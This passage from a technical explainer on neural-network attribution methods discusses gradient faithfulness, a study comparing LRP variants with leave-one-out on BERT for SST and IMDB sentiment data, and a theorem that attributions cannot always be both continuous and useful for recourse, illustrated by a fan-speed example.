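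Their definition also doesn't specify how large a small change can be. At (1.01, 1), the gradient correctly shows that x2 has no effect, but only until x2 rises by 0.01. In a deep ReLU network, where the borders between linear regions are close together, a score can be perfectly faithful by this definition and still be wrong for every change large enough for a person to see.

### LRP and leave-one-out in transformers

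Leave-one-out lies between the two kinds of test, since it removes features completely but only one at a time. It needs one forward pass per feature, which is too slow for routine use, so You and colleagues tested how well LRP approximates it. They used BERT, a transformer for text, on movie reviews from SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains longer reviews. For each text, they computed the correlation between the words' LRP scores and their leave-one-out scores.

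The two LRP variants in the comparison treat attention differently. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values that they average, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives everything to the values. The table also has the result of a removal test, the gap between removing the least important words first and removing the most important words first (higher is better):

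| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You et al. conclude that propagating relevance through the softmax is a major source of error in AttnLRP. For instance, when all attention scores are equal, the softmax still outputs equal positive weights, and LRP spreads relevance over them even if the inputs hardly matter. Bypassing the softmax in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. The evidence is strong on SST, where the correlation more than doubled, but on IMDB the correlation barely changed.

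The removal gaps cast doubt on leave-one-out as a reference, so a low correlation with it is not enough to show that an explanation is wrong. On IMDB, both LRP variants did about twice as well as leave-one-out at finding the words whose removal changes the prediction. This may be because leave-one-out misses redundant inputs. For the max function at (1.01, 1), it gives both variables almost nothing, because the output barely changes unless both are removed. A long review that calls a film "dull" in one sentence and "boring" in the next has the same structure.

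Both variants build on LRP-ε rather than the alpha-beta rule, and the study doesn't measure continuity. It also tests only one type of transformer and removes words by masking them, which can produce texts unlike any the model has seen. Integrated gradients did poorly on every measure in the study even though it is implementation invariant, so invariance doesn't guarantee faithfulness either.

### Explanations that have to jump

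Continuity can conflict with recourse, the use of explanations to help people change a decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven require the attribution scores to point toward a change that is within the user's reach and would lead to the desired outcome, whenever such a change exists. They proved that no attribution method can meet this requirement for every model and also always be continuous.

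Suppose a fan vibrates dangerously at speeds near 1,000 revolutions per minute. A model with one feature, the fan's speed x, outputs |x − 1,000|, the distance from that dangerous speed. The fan is safe when the output is at least 100. The operator can change the speed by at most 120.

At 950, slowing down by 50 makes the fan safe, while speeding up would take 150, which is out of reach, so the score must be negative. At 1,050 the reverse is true, so the score must be positive. A continuous score that is negative at 950 and positive at 1,050 has to be zero somewhere in between. But at every speed in between, some change within reach would make the fan safe, and a score of zero doesn't point to it.

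Additional features don't help if they don't affect the vibration. The score for speed still has to pass through zero, and changing only the other features would leave the fan unsafe.

The theorem guarantees a failure at one or more inputs but doesn't establish how common failures are. SmoothGrad, for example, has the correct sign at every speed except exactly 1,000, but close to 1,000 its score is so small that an operator could easily conclude that speed doesn't matter. The plain gradient is −1 below 1,000 and 1 above it, so here the jump carries the information the operator needs.

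Conserving methods such as LRP fail at this task for a simpler reason. With one feature, the score has to equal the output, which is 50 at both 950 and 1,050. The score is continuous, but it doesn't show the operator whether to speed up or slow down.

An explanation can avoid the theorem by offering more than one option. Between 980 and 1,020, slowing down and speeding up are both within reach, so the explanation could list both. As the speed rises, speeding up joins the list at 980 and slowing down leaves it at 1,020. The operator therefore always has at least one valid option, and neither option has to pass through zero.
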